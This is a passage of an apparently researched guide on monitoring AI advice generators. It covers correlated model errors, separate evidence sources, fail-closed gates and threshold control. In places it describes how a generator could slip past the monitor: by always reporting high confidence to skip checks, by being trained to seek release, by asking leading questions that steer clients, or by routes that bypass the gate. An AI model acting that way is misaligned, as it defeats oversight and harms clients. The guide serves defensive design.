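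*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from another developer, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. On those questions, a firm that used one model to check the other would almost always get the same wrong answer from both, even though they came from different suppliers.

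*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and their versions tended to fail on the same inputs. This time the programmers were coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and run software. The study ran 48 working versions, written in three programming languages by models from several suppliers, on a million random inputs each. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

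Voting still helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. However, one version failed 10,469 times, more than half the total for all 48. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Adding a second and third monitor could similarly protect a firm if one monitor is unusually poor, but would do less about mistakes that most models make.

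Firms should not apply the numbers from either programming study directly to advice. A program has one correct output for each input, whereas a monitor judges a draft it did not write, which may be easier than writing a good one. The studies suggest that firms should test pairs of models before choosing one, because pairs of different models ranged from 0.80 to 2.40 on Nogueira and colleagues' scale, where 0 means independence.

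*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also finds that the benefit of combining programs varies with the specification, the programming language and the way the models generate the code. It notes a theoretical result that components built by deliberately different methods can do even better together than independent ones. This is an argument for a monitor that works differently from the generator, rather than another large language model.

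### A small trained classifier

A classifier is a model that does one narrow job, in this case labelling text as compliant or non-compliant. Its developers train it on many labelled examples, adjusting it until its labels match theirs. It can be small enough to run quickly and cheaply, but someone has to produce the examples, and the classifier is likely to be weakest on breaches unlike any of them.

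In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Chinese financial regulation. It is about a fiftieth the size of the best general-purpose model they compared it with. They tested both on 1,020 question-and-answer pairs labelled by three experts. On the answers, the classifier's F1 score was 85.4 and the larger model's was 64.1. F1 combines the share of breaches that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so it does not by itself give the miss rate. A score of 85.4 could mean that the classifier misses 5% of breaches and about 78% of its alarms are correct, or that it misses 22% and about 94% are correct.

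The classifier's small size does not make it independent. Dou and colleagues adapted it from a Qwen model and used a much larger Qwen model to extract prohibited behaviour from 3,120 regulatory documents. Experts reviewed the resulting categories, but several Qwen models labelled the training answers by majority vote, and the researchers compared those labels with human ones on only 50 examples. If Qwen models tend to misread a rule in the same way, the vote won't correct the mistake and the classifier will learn it. A firm whose generator is also a Qwen model should therefore be especially careful to test for violations that both the generator and the classifier miss.

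The classifier receives the question, the answer and a list of prohibited categories, such as money laundering and lending fraud, but not the client's file. It might catch an answer that explains how to avoid reporting a transaction, but it cannot assess whether holding 85% in shares suits the 61-year-old client unless the conversation mentions her mortgage. It needs the answer as well as the question because 2.9% of the test pairs combined a harmless question with a non-compliant answer.

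### Coded rules and formal logic

A coded rule compares facts with a fixed condition. In Kukreja and colleagues' system, the language model must present its draft as a list of portfolio weights. Ordinary code then calculates the portfolio's volatility, average fee, concentration, largest holding and largest sector, and compares each with a limit. Concentration is the sum of the squared weights, so a portfolio with 85% in one fund and 15% in another scores 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The code would reject this portfolio because the limit for aggressive investors is 0.25.

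Across all models and prompting methods, 67% of first drafts broke at least one limit. The code replaced each of these with the nearest portfolio that met all the limits. No failures remained, which was inevitable because the repair and the test used the same limits. Those limits were illustrative and did not come from any regulator's rules. The result shows that code can enforce a limit reliably, but not that the resulting portfolios are suitable.

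Fixed-rule checks take very little time. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a rule-based monitor for software that processes tables of data. The monitor makes no calls to a language model and takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in tasks that last about 16 to 37 seconds on average. It catches faults such as a step that silently deletes most of the rows but leaves a plausible table. Khurana argues that a language model cannot detect some faults of this kind in its own output. For an advice firm, the main expense would be writing the rules and keeping them up to date.

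Coded rules share no training data or base model with the generator, though they may rely on the same client summary. Ghanem says of such checks, "Coverage, not independence, is their weakness." They detect only the breaches someone wrote them to detect.

The firm can also write its rules as statements in formal logic and use a program called a solver to determine whether the facts of a draft satisfy them. A solver can also consider every possible case at once. It might prove, for example, that a client who needs her money within a year can never receive a recommendation for a fund that borrows to invest, whatever her other questionnaire answers. But the proof doesn't show that the firm stated the rules correctly. If the firm wrote "one year" where the regulation requires two, the proof would be valid, but the monitor would still approve drafts that breach the regulation.

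Code is well suited to checking disclosures and limits because the software can read the facts it needs and the requirements leave little room for interpretation. A program can easily check that a required warning is present or that a fee is below a ceiling, but it might still pass a warning that the next sentence contradicts.

Suitability is harder to check with fixed rules because it depends on how several facts relate to one another, and some may appear only in conversation. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, treats a recommendation as a conflict if it contradicts the client's cash needs, time horizon or tolerance for losses, and it judges the conversation as a whole. According to *Between the Lines* (2026), even whether a reply counts as investment advice depends on the earlier dialogue and on who the user is. A programmer would struggle to anticipate every way a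 client might reveal that she needs her savings soon.

Suppose the generator spreads the 61-year-old client's 85% equally over four share funds and puts the rest in a bond fund. The concentration falls to about 0.20 and no holding exceeds 22%, so the portfolio is within both limits for an aggressive investor, but it is just as unsuitable as before. It would exceed the limit of 0.12 for conservative investors, but the code applies that limit only if an earlier step has classified the client as conservative, and she ticked the box for high risk.

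The firm could add a rule that nobody who needs money within three years may hold more than 20% in shares. This would stop the draft, but it would also wrongly flag a client who needs only a small part of her savings in that time. The firm could write an exception for her and then another for the next client, but each exception would make the rules harder to maintain.

A language model or a person can weigh such facts without a separate rule for every combination, but it is hard to establish how well either does this. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a trial of Google's g-AMIE, which interviews patients but must leave individual medical advice to a physician. The system includes a guardrail agent to keep such advice out of its replies. In simulated consultations, none of its replies definitely contained individual advice. Under the same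 restriction, primary care physicians gave individual advice in 15% of scenarios, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 5%.

This is one of the few tests of a guardrail on advice, and the result is encouraging. However, only one evaluator rated compliance, and three people who had labelled earlier dialogues sometimes disagreed about what counted as individual advice. The comparison with clinicians also does not show how many improper drafts the guardrail agent received or stopped, so it gives no miss rate.

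### Rules that a language model writes

Because writing hundreds of rules is slow, a firm may ask a language model to translate regulations into code. The resulting monitor is still fast and consistent, and specialists can inspect its rules. But those rules contain the model's interpretation of the regulations. If the same model generates the advice, both components may contain the same misreading. The monitor would then miss every breach that follows from that misreading, because the code applies its rules the same way each time.

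Ron and colleagues' experiment is a useful parallel, since their agents also turned a written specification into code. Of the 48 versions, 27 made no errors on a million inputs, so models can do this very well. Most faults in the others came from a few difficult clauses. One clause required the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many versions instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different suppliers made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Another clause was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some versions interpreted it differently from the researchers' reference program.

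All 48 versions had already passed 200 random test cases, which did not reveal these faults. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 such cases. Suitability rules are usually vaguer than geometry, so a firm that uses a model to write them needs specialists to compare each rule with the regulation and to test it on cases close to its boundaries.

### Combining monitors

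A firm can also use several monitors together. Suppose the firm in the running example adds coded rules that catch 120 of the 200 breaches, such as missing disclosures and broken limits, and that these include 17 of the 37 breaches its language model missed. If the gate blocks any draft that either monitor flags, the number of breaches that get through falls from 37 to 20.

The improvement depends on how many of the existing misses the rules can catch. If they could have caught only 5 of the 37, escapes would have fallen only to 32, even though the rules still covered 120 breaches. The rules also do not make the language model more independent. It still misses a quarter of the 80 breaches that the rules cannot decide, which accounts for all 20 remaining escapes.

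The firm could instead add a second language model with the same error rates as the first, and block a draft if either flags it. Each monitor raises a false alarm on 3% of compliant suggestions, so if their errors are independent, both pass such a suggestion 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of the time. They would wrongly flag the other 5.91% of the 9,800 compliant suggestions, or about 579, almost twice the original 294. But escapes would fall from 37 to about 7, because a breach would escape only if both monitors missed it.

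| Arrangement | Escapes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One language model | 37 | 294 |
| Language model and coded rules, either can block | 20 | 294 |
| Two language models with independent errors, either can block | 7 | 579 |
| Two language models with identical errors, either can block | 37 | 294 |
| Two language models with independent errors, both must object | 67 | 9 |

The table assumes that the coded rules raise no false alarms. It also shows why a small increase in false alarms is not necessarily good: a second model that adds few may be repeating the first model's verdicts, in which case it will barely reduce escapes either. The errors of two real models will probably fall somewhere between identical and independent, and a firm has to test the models together to find out where.

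Requiring both models to object almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed violations. This might be reasonable for minor matters of style, but it is hard to justify for suitability.

A majority vote of three models is a compromise that would leave 18 escapes and 26 false alarms if the models' errors were independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' groups of three programs, voting achieved only 43% of the predicted gain in reliability. If it achieved the same share of the predicted reduction in escapes here, about 29 would remain. The firm would be paying for three models and still have more escapes than with one model and a good set of coded rules.

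None of these arrangements would protect the 61-year-old client if every monitor relied on a summary that left out her mortgage and retirement date.

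## Giving the monitor its own data and its own reading of the rules

A hypothetical client signs a questionnaire that asks how strongly he agrees, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I would rather earn less than risk a loss". He answers 5 every time, so he is a cautious investor. When the generator summarizes his file, it wrongly classifies him as "adventurous" because his scores are high. It then drafts a recommendation to put most of his savings in a fund of emerging-market shares.

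The monitor runs on a different supplier's model and has a rule against recommending high-risk funds to cautious clients. It checks the summary, finds the word "adventurous" and approves the fund. If it had read the signed questionnaire, it would have flagged the draft as a breach.

A more capable model would not solve this. The firm probably has another client who really is adventurous and whose summary and draft are identical. A monitor that receives only the summary, the draft and the rules has no basis for distinguishing the two clients. If it flagged the cautious client's breach, it would also raise a false alarm for the adventurous client.

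Adding monitors also helps less if they all read the same summary. Suppose errors in the summary caused 20 of the monitor's 37 misses in the running example. Adding a second language model with otherwise independent errors would then leave about 22 breaches undetected, rather than 7, because both models would miss those 20.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how well three language models found errors in generated text with and without the source material behind it. They averaged the share of faulty items that each model flagged and the share of sound items that it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model without the source scored 0.587, and the worst model with it scored 0.775. Using a more expensive model did not close the gap, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

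In one of their examples, an assistant told a user that its documents did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A model that saw only this careful answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it could also read the documents, it found a price range in the first one and flagged the answer. The researchers, who work for the company Hosho, did not test financial advice, but the client with the wrong risk profile poses the same problem.

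Later components seldom repair such errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. The executor and critic corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### The three-way match

Accounts departments have long checked invoices against separate evidence before paying them. A clerk compares the purchase order, the warehouse's receipt for the goods and the supplier's invoice. If the firm ordered 100 chairs, received 80 and got an invoice for 100, the clerk holds the payment. The check works because the buyer, the warehouse and the supplier each write their own document. If the warehouse copied its receipt from the invoice, all three documents would agree and the firm would pay for 20 missing chairs. Similarly, a monitor that relies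 on the generator's summary can miss the generator's errors because it has no separate evidence to compare with the summary.

An advice firm can check the draft against the client's signed questionnaire and the product register, the firm's list of funds with their risk ratings and charges. In the example, the questionnaire shows a cautious client and the register shows a high-risk fund, so ordinary code could stop the draft. In a test on payments, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that requiring approval from separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

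Accountants know that an order, receipt and invoice can all agree even if the firm never needed the 100 chairs it ordered. Similarly, a draft can match every field in the client's file and still be poor advice.

### Who should supply each input

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording which components see raw output and which see only summaries. An advice firm can do this for each of the monitor's inputs and then decide who should supply that input.

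| Input | Who should supply it | Generator error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Client record | The team that keeps signed forms and account data | A wrong risk profile or a missing debt |
| Product register | The team that approves products for sale | A risk rating or fee copied from an old brochure |
| Rule text | The compliance function, from the regulator's text | An outdated or misquoted rule |
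| Conversation | The app or telephone system that recorded it | A remark that the generator left out |
| Generator's reasons | The generator, after the monitor's first verdict | A false belief behind the advice |

The monitor should fetch the client record using the client number from the login session, not one supplied by the generator. Otherwise, a generator that confuses two households with the same surname could send the monitor to the wrong file, and the monitor could miss the error because the draft would match that file. The monitor should also look up each fund in the register by its identification code. If the code is not there, the gate should hold the draft, because the generator may have invented the fund.

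For some clients, the monitor needs more than a signed questionnaire. The 61-year-old did tick the box for high risk, so the monitor also needs her mortgage, savings and retirement date from the account records to check whether that risk suits her.

Clients often mention their plans only in conversation, so the monitor should receive the full transcript, not the generator's recap. On a telephone service, the transcript may contain misheard words. A second speech-recognition program could separately transcribe the recording, or at least the drug names and amounts of money in it.

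### Whether to show the monitor the generator's reasons

The generator can usually explain its draft, and the explanation may contain a fact that the monitor has missed. If the client said this morning that he had inherited £200,000, a monitor that overlooked the remark might flag a suitable fund. An explanation can also expose a mistake. If the generator writes that it chose the fund because the client is adventurous, but his questionnaire answers contradict this, a monitor with the questionnaire can flag the error.

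A fluent explanation could persuade the monitor to approve a breach, though the evidence for this is indirect. When Kumar and colleagues' models checked news summaries, having the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that improvement. If an accurate summary can do this much harm, a confident defence of a bad draft may well do more. Ghanem similarly argues that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first no longer forms an independent view.

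As a reasonable compromise, the monitor could give its first verdict without seeing the reasons. If it flags the draft, it then reads the reasons and checks each factual claim in them against the client record or transcript. The gate releases the draft only if the records confirm the claims and the claims resolve the objection. In the running example, the monitor would take this second look at 457 of the month's 10,000 drafts, which would add little work. It would not use the reasons to look for breaches in drafts it had already passed, but the firm could have it reread a sample of those with the reasons included.

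### Read-only access, separate indexes and separate examples

The monitor should be able to read client records but not change them, so that a fault in the monitor can't corrupt the evidence for later checks. Restricting what the generator can change matters even more. If it wrongly saves "adventurous" to the client's file, a monitor that reads the file instead of the summary will find the same error, so the monitor should use fields that only the client or the records team can write, such as the answers on the signed form.

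Rules and product documents usually reach a language model through a retrieval index. The index typically stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. If the generator and the monitor share an index that lacks a new rule, neither can find it. The monitor can also miss a rule if it relies on the generator's query. For example, if the generator searches for the benefits of emerging-market funds, the results it passes to the monitor may not include the passage on a client's capacity for loss.

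The monitor should have its own index, which the compliance function builds from original documents, and should base its queries on the client record and the rule it is checking. It can retrieve more than it needs, because Kumar and colleagues found that placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document was worse, and raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer.

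Training examples need the same separation. If the monitor learns from old suggestions that the advice team labelled, it will learn to accept that team's mistakes. The monitor also must not have access to its test cases. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, had language models write code to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized. Bae discarded the first round after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of its 78 logs. In that round, models given no legal text named the correct revenue ceiling every time. After Bae isolated them from the project files, they named it in 60% of cases.

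The people who label test cases should also work from original documents. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 answers that an answer key marked wrong but human annotators judged correct. Language models with only the key scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while models with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

Even a monitor with good sources may not use them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained contradicting evidence that the agents had not used. For a field such as risk profile, a firm can use a few lines of code to compare the summary with the signed form, instead of relying on a language model to notice a conflict.

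### When both components use the same wrong rule

Suppose a firm's policy manual requires a check on capacity for loss only for clients over 65, although the regulator's rule covers everyone. The compliance team copies the manual into both the generator's prompt and the monitor's rules. The generator's draft ignores a 61-year-old client's mortgage, and the monitor approves it despite having the mortgage record.

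Testing would not reveal the error if the testers also relied on the manual. Specialists would not write a seeded case like hers, and reviewers would label her advice as compliant, so the firm could measure a miss rate of zero on breaches of this kind. Ghanem notes more generally that an error in a specification passes every check against that specification.

Official certification does not guarantee that software applies the rules correctly. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes a case in New South Wales where the law on counting votes was ambiguous and the official specification contradicted itself. The certified counting software used the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election.

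One remedy is to have two people write the firm's interpretation separately and compare the results. The two versions will probably differ a lot. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that when three experienced coders, working entirely apart, translated the same parts of Australia's copyright law into formal logic, none of their rules matched exactly and only about 3% matched in meaning. Agreeing on key terms first reduces such differences, but it can also build one person's misreading into both versions. Choosing people with different training may help, since Burdon (2024) identifies distinct computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpreting the same obligations.

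Software can find the cases where two versions of a rule conflict. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results, and one of the models wrote some of these up as short stories for a lawyer to decide. About half of the pairs of trees that had enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one case. In a story about software that infers people's race for the police, eight models split four to four on whether the AI Act bans it, which matches a real dispute among lawyers.

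Comparing the two versions cannot reveal an error that both contain. Two of Vernie and Grabmair's models misread a rule on unfair contract terms in the same way, so the solver found no disagreement on that point. A firm that generates both versions with language models therefore faces the same problem of shared errors that it faces with the generator and monitor.

The rule's owner, the person in compliance who decides how the firm interprets it, should approve the result. Ghanem recommends this kind of review for errors in specifications. Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) summarises research by Ben Green and colleagues, who found that the divide between computer science and law leads to errors when people turn law into software. A lawyer who cannot read code can still judge whether a 61-year-old with a mortgage should pass, so the owner should approve a set of borderline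 cases along with the rules. But the owner may have written the mistaken manual, and only a court can settle what a law means.

Decisions made outside the firm can further test a reading of the rules. Bae's coded reading of Korean law agreed with 89.1% of 10,901 statements in which listed companies disclosed whether they were small or medium-sized. For the early years, agreement was only 83% to 86% until Bae added a transitional provision from outside the law's main text, which raised it to 89% to 90%. One clause had two possible readings, and the disclosures supported Bae's in 130 of the 189 cases where the readings differed. The disclosures show how companies applied the law, but they don't prove that the companies applied it correctly. An advice firm could compare its own reading with ombudsman decisions and with cases in which the regulator required compensation.

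### Official rules that software can read

In August 2026, the FCA launched an interface that lets software retrieve its Handbook of rules and guidance for UK financial firms. According to the FCA's *Launch of Handbook API*, the service is free to registered users and supplies the latest version in a structured format. Smith, in *Making compliance simpler*, an article for the FCA, suggests that firms use it to map rules to products, track changes and supply data to AI tools. Its main benefit for a monitor is that the compliance function no longer has to rely on a manual or an old copy for a rule's wording.

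If the generator also uses the interface, the two components share a source. This is much less worrying than a shared summary because the text comes from the body that makes the rules, though it can still contain faults. If the website differs from the legal instrument approved by the FCA's board, the FCA treats the instrument as definitive. After redesigning the Handbook website in September 2025, the FCA warned that some tables and annexes might not display correctly.

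Even with the interface, someone still has to decide what the rules mean, such as what makes a fund suitable. The FCA calls its Handbook machine-readable because a computer can search and read every part of it, but a computer cannot run the text as a program. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* describes a more ambitious proposal from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for governments to publish official versions of rules that computers can apply directly. Firms would no longer have to write their own interpretations, but an error in the official version would reach every firm at once, much as the faulty specification did in New South Wales.

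A more immediate difficulty is that last year's advice must be checked against last year's rules. The interface provides current and future versions but returns an error for past dates, although the Handbook website does display past versions. The firm should therefore keep dated copies and a register of which rule replaced which.

An incomplete register of rules can make a language model less likely to notice that a rule is outdated. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave four models answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. When given only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a register that omitted the new standards and listed the old ones as in force, Gemini caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9,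 Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Labelling the register as an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but false alarms also returned on standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. A firm could instead have ordinary code check the register and have the language model compare the texts without seeing the register, then hold the draft if either finds a replacement.

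Models can also ignore a correct document. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that models grading answers against a supplied reference often rely on what they learned in training when the two conflict. This could help if the supplied rule is wrong. But if a pension allowance changed after the model was trained, the monitor might keep applying the old figure even when given the new one, so coded rules are safer for such numbers.

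### Separate access and data minimisation

Separate access means another component, and perhaps another company, handles the client's personal data. Privacy staff may object that this conflicts with data minimisation. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing, and the UK GDPR uses the same words.

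The requirement that data be adequate supports giving the monitor more than a summary. A summary that omits the mortgage is inadequate for deciding whether the 61-year-old can afford a loss. Article 5 also requires firms to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data, and comparing the summary with the signed form is one way to find errors.

But limiting data to what is necessary rules out giving the monitor the whole file for convenience. Kumar and colleagues found that models given only the most relevant 11% of the source text still found 98% as many errors as with the full source. That 11% was the text closest to the claims under review, and selecting text this way is a poor way to detect omissions. For example, a draft that never mentions a mortgage would not lead the monitor to the mortgage record.

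The compliance function should instead list the fields each rule requires and supply them for every draft. A suitability check might need the client's risk answers, age, retirement date, debts, savings and expected withdrawals, but not her name, address or card payments. For some rules, the records system could send the monitor only a "yes" or "no" answer to a question such as "Will this client need more than a fifth of her savings within three years?" The rule's owner would have to approve how the system calculates the answer, since an error there would mislead the monitor just as a bad summary does.

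Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, so a provider of medical advice must make sure that its exception covers the monitor as well as the generator.

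## Giving the monitor authority and protecting it from the advice team

A monitor with accurate records and the right rules protects clients only if the system acts on its verdicts and the advice team cannot weaken it. This depends partly on how the software behaves, such as what the gate does when no verdict arrives, and partly on people, such as who controls the monitor's settings and budget.

### Placing the gate

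The gate should control the only route from the generator to the recipient. The generator writes each draft to a queue that only the gate can read. It has no login for the app, the email system or the text-message service. If a draft passes, the monitor returns a signed approval with the client number, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the draft, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The delivery service recalculates the fingerprint and sends the draft only if the two codes match.

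If, for example, a formatting tool shortens an approved suggestion to fit a phone screen and cuts off the risk warning, the fingerprint no longer matches and the shortened version has to go back to the monitor. The approval has an expiry time because a client's circumstances may change, or the firm may withdraw a fund, between approval and delivery.

Chat apps often display an answer while the model is still writing it, before any check of the full text is complete. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 guide to its Azure OpenAI service, describes a filter for hate, violence and similar content. When a customer's app streamed answers, the service sent each segment as soon as it was ready and stopped if the filter detected something harmful. That may be acceptable for offensive language, but a client could read "put 85% in this fund" before the monitor had seen the rest of the draft. An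 advice system should therefore show nothing until the monitor has checked the whole draft, even though the client has to wait.

Other routes are easier to overlook. For example, the app may reuse stored answers, or an adviser may copy an unchecked draft into an email. Engineers from outside the advice team can look for these routes by trying to send drafts with no approval, an expired approval or another client's approval, and confirming that nothing arrives.

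### When the monitor is slow or down

If no verdict arrives in time, the gate can release the draft ("failing open") or hold it ("failing closed"). Microsoft's filter failed open. When it was down or too slow, the request still succeeded, and the only sign was an error message in one field of the response. A developer who didn't check that field would have treated the answer as filtered.

Suppose that in a second month the firm in the running example has the same arrangement, and 50 of its 10,000 suggestions go out unchecked when the monitor times out. Long conversations and complicated files take the monitor longest, and the generator is also more likely to get them wrong. If 11% of the unchecked suggestions are breaches, the firm should expect 50 × 0.11 = 5.5 breaches, compared with 50 × 0.02 = 1 at the average breach rate of 2%. None would count as a miss, because the monitor never gave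 a verdict, so the firm could report an unchanged miss rate while more bad advice reached clients.

The gate should therefore hold the draft whenever the monitor times out or returns an error message or an unreadable verdict. At ten minutes each, one person could review all 50 drafts in a little over eight hours. Holding drafts causes much more disruption if the monitor fails on the day of a market crash, when thousands of clients ask what to do. The firm needs spare capacity for such days, and compliance staff should approve in advance a message that tells clients when to expect an answer.

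Holding a suggestion can do harm. A patient who asks whether to stop taking a painkiller may need an answer within the hour, so the standard message should include the number of a nurse or an emergency service. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance what a machine may do when there is no time to consult anyone. The main condition is that the organisation can reverse the action soon enough. While the monitor is down, an advice firm could let its app keep showing balances and opening hours, but not let it suggest that a client transfer a pension, which may be impossible to undo.

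### Releasing, blocking or referring a draft

When the monitor does return a verdict, the gate releases drafts that pass and can either block flagged drafts outright or refer them to a person. In the running example's first month, the monitor flagged 457 drafts, of which 163 were breaches and 294 were compliant. Blocking all of them would stop the breaches but also deny 294 clients good advice.

A reviewer could release the 294 and correct the 163 breaches. At ten minutes each, this would take about 76 hours a month, or half of one person's working time. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they released a tenth of the breaches, escapes would rise from 37 to about 53. The firm should therefore block drafts that break a clear limit, such as a ban on selling a fund to retail clients, and refer to reviewers only those that require judgement. If the reviewers fall behind, drafts should stay in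 the queue, since releasing them automatically after a set time would be another form of failing open.

### A guarantee that holds for any generator

A monitor's miss rate on one generator's drafts may not apply to the next version of that generator. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft, September 2026) analyzes mathematically when a safety guarantee holds whatever the generator does. It studies control systems in which an unverified program proposes actions, a checker admits or rejects them, and a safe backup takes over after a rejection.

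They conclude that the checker has to control the whole set of actions it would admit, not just its error rate on each proposal. In an advice system, the monitor would use the client's record to draw up a list of permitted funds and amounts, and the gate would release only suggestions on that list. The theorem then states that, for the worst possible generator,

chance of releasing an unacceptable suggestion = chance that the list contains an unacceptable item.

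The proof is that no generator can get an unacceptable item released if every item on the list is acceptable, but if the list contains an unacceptable item, some generator will propose it.

Suppose a client's list has at most a 1% chance of containing an unsuitable fund, whatever the generator has done before. Even if the firm replaced its generator with a badly trained or hostile one, the chance of releasing an unsuitable fund would still be at most 1% per suggestion. Over 12 monthly suggestions to the same client, the total risk would be at most 12%, plus a small allowance for failures of the backup and of the design's assumptions. A poor generator would mainly make the service less useful, because more of its drafts would suggest funds that are not on the list.

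A monitor that judges each draft separately offers no such protection. Wan and colleagues give the example of a checker that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals. If a generator submits ten unsafe proposals and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%, and with fifty proposals it is 92%.

The monitor may still use some information from the generator. If the generator names three funds and the monitor approves only those that are also on the monitor's own list, the generator can narrow the choice but cannot add funds to that list. Wan and colleagues consider this kind of dependence harmless.

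A waiver based on the generator's confidence, by contrast, can leave the risk without any limit. If a firm saves time by skipping the check whenever the generator reports at least 95% confidence, a generator that always reports 95% will never be checked. This can happen even if the generator isn't hostile. It may mistake a cautious client for an adventurous one and still report high confidence in its advice. Training that rewards it for getting drafts released may also make it report high confidence more often.

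Any route around the gate has a similar effect. The share of bad suggestions is at least the share of suggestions that bypass the gate times the breach rate among those suggestions. With the 50 timeouts, this minimum is 0.5% × 11% = 0.055% of all suggestions, or 5.5 in 10,000. The monitor's quality does not affect this minimum, and the guarantee does not limit the 11% breach rate.

### How far advice rules meet the assumptions

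The guarantee requires a single gate that cannot be bypassed, a safe backup, and a limit on the list's errors that holds for every generator. Unverified content from the generator must not be able to make the list less safe.

Rules about products and amounts fit these assumptions fairly well. Code can calculate in advance which funds the firm may sell to a client, the largest share of her savings that may go into each, and the highest permitted fee. Wan and colleagues recommend this kind of fixed calculation because it adds no random error, so the main remaining risk is errors in the facts.

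Those errors can still be large. Their paper notes that if 13 estimates are each correct with 95% probability, and their errors are independent, all 13 are correct only 51% of the time. A suitability list that relies on 13 facts about a client has the same problem, although an error in one fact will not always change the list.

They also prove a limit for cases in which the evidence barely distinguishes two situations. Take a cautious client, for whom a fund is unsuitable, and an adventurous one, for whom it is suitable. Let α be the chance that the cautious client's list contains something unsuitable, and β the chance that the adventurous client's list leaves out the fund. Let δ measure how well the evidence distinguishes the two clients, from 0 if it looks the same for both to 1 if it always tells them apart. Then

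α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.6 and the firm wants to refuse the adventurous client no more than 5% of the time, the risk for the cautious client is at least 35%. Changing the monitor's model or threshold cannot avoid this. The firm can collect better evidence, permit only funds that suit both clients, or refer both to a person.

Advice also differs from the paper's setting because the generator often conducts the interview. It could ask leading questions that get a client to say she is comfortable with risk, and the monitor would find this in the transcript. The firm can guard against this by using the transcript only to remove funds from the list, not to add them. This is safer, but it slows the process down, because a client who mentions an inheritance would have to update his signed record or speak to a member of staff before riskier funds became available.

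This approach works less well for suitability in the full sense, because no code can list every acceptable piece of advice. A list can keep a high-risk fund away from a cautious client, but it cannot stop the generator from describing a permitted fund as "guaranteed". A language model still has to check the wording of each draft, and that check is not guaranteed to work. Many firms also reach clients through several routes, such as an app, a telephone service and human advisers. Wan and colleagues' proof covers a system with one gate, and they note that a system with several would need a new analysis.

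### Who controls the thresholds

A firm can weaken a monitor in small steps. After complaints from the advice team, it might raise the threshold for flagging a draft from a 5% chance of a breach to 8% before one product launch, and to 12% before the next. Each change may seem reasonable at the time, but together they let through many drafts that the monitor would have flagged at 5%.

One way to protect the monitor from the advice team is to make it easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Microsoft let customers choose how severe content had to be before its filter blocked it, but required them to get its approval before switching the filter off. An advice firm could let anyone stop the release of suggestions or make the threshold stricter. Only the monitor's owner, a named person outside the advice team, could loosen it, and only after running the seeded cases at the new setting and recording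 how many more breaches the monitor would miss.

Ghanem would reserve several other decisions for an accountable person who is independent of the team that builds or runs the models. These include disabling a control, changing the requirements, and retraining or replacing any model. Retraining or replacing the generator should also be this person's decision unless its drafts have to come from a sound list, because a new generator may make errors that the monitor has never encountered.

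Requiring the owner's approval slows corrections to the monitor's rules. If a faulty rule causes most of the 294 false alarms a month, the firm will wrongly hold up to ten suggestions a day until the owner approves a correction. A deputy who can approve corrections within hours would help, provided the deputy does not report to the head of advice either.

### Training the generator on the monitor's verdicts

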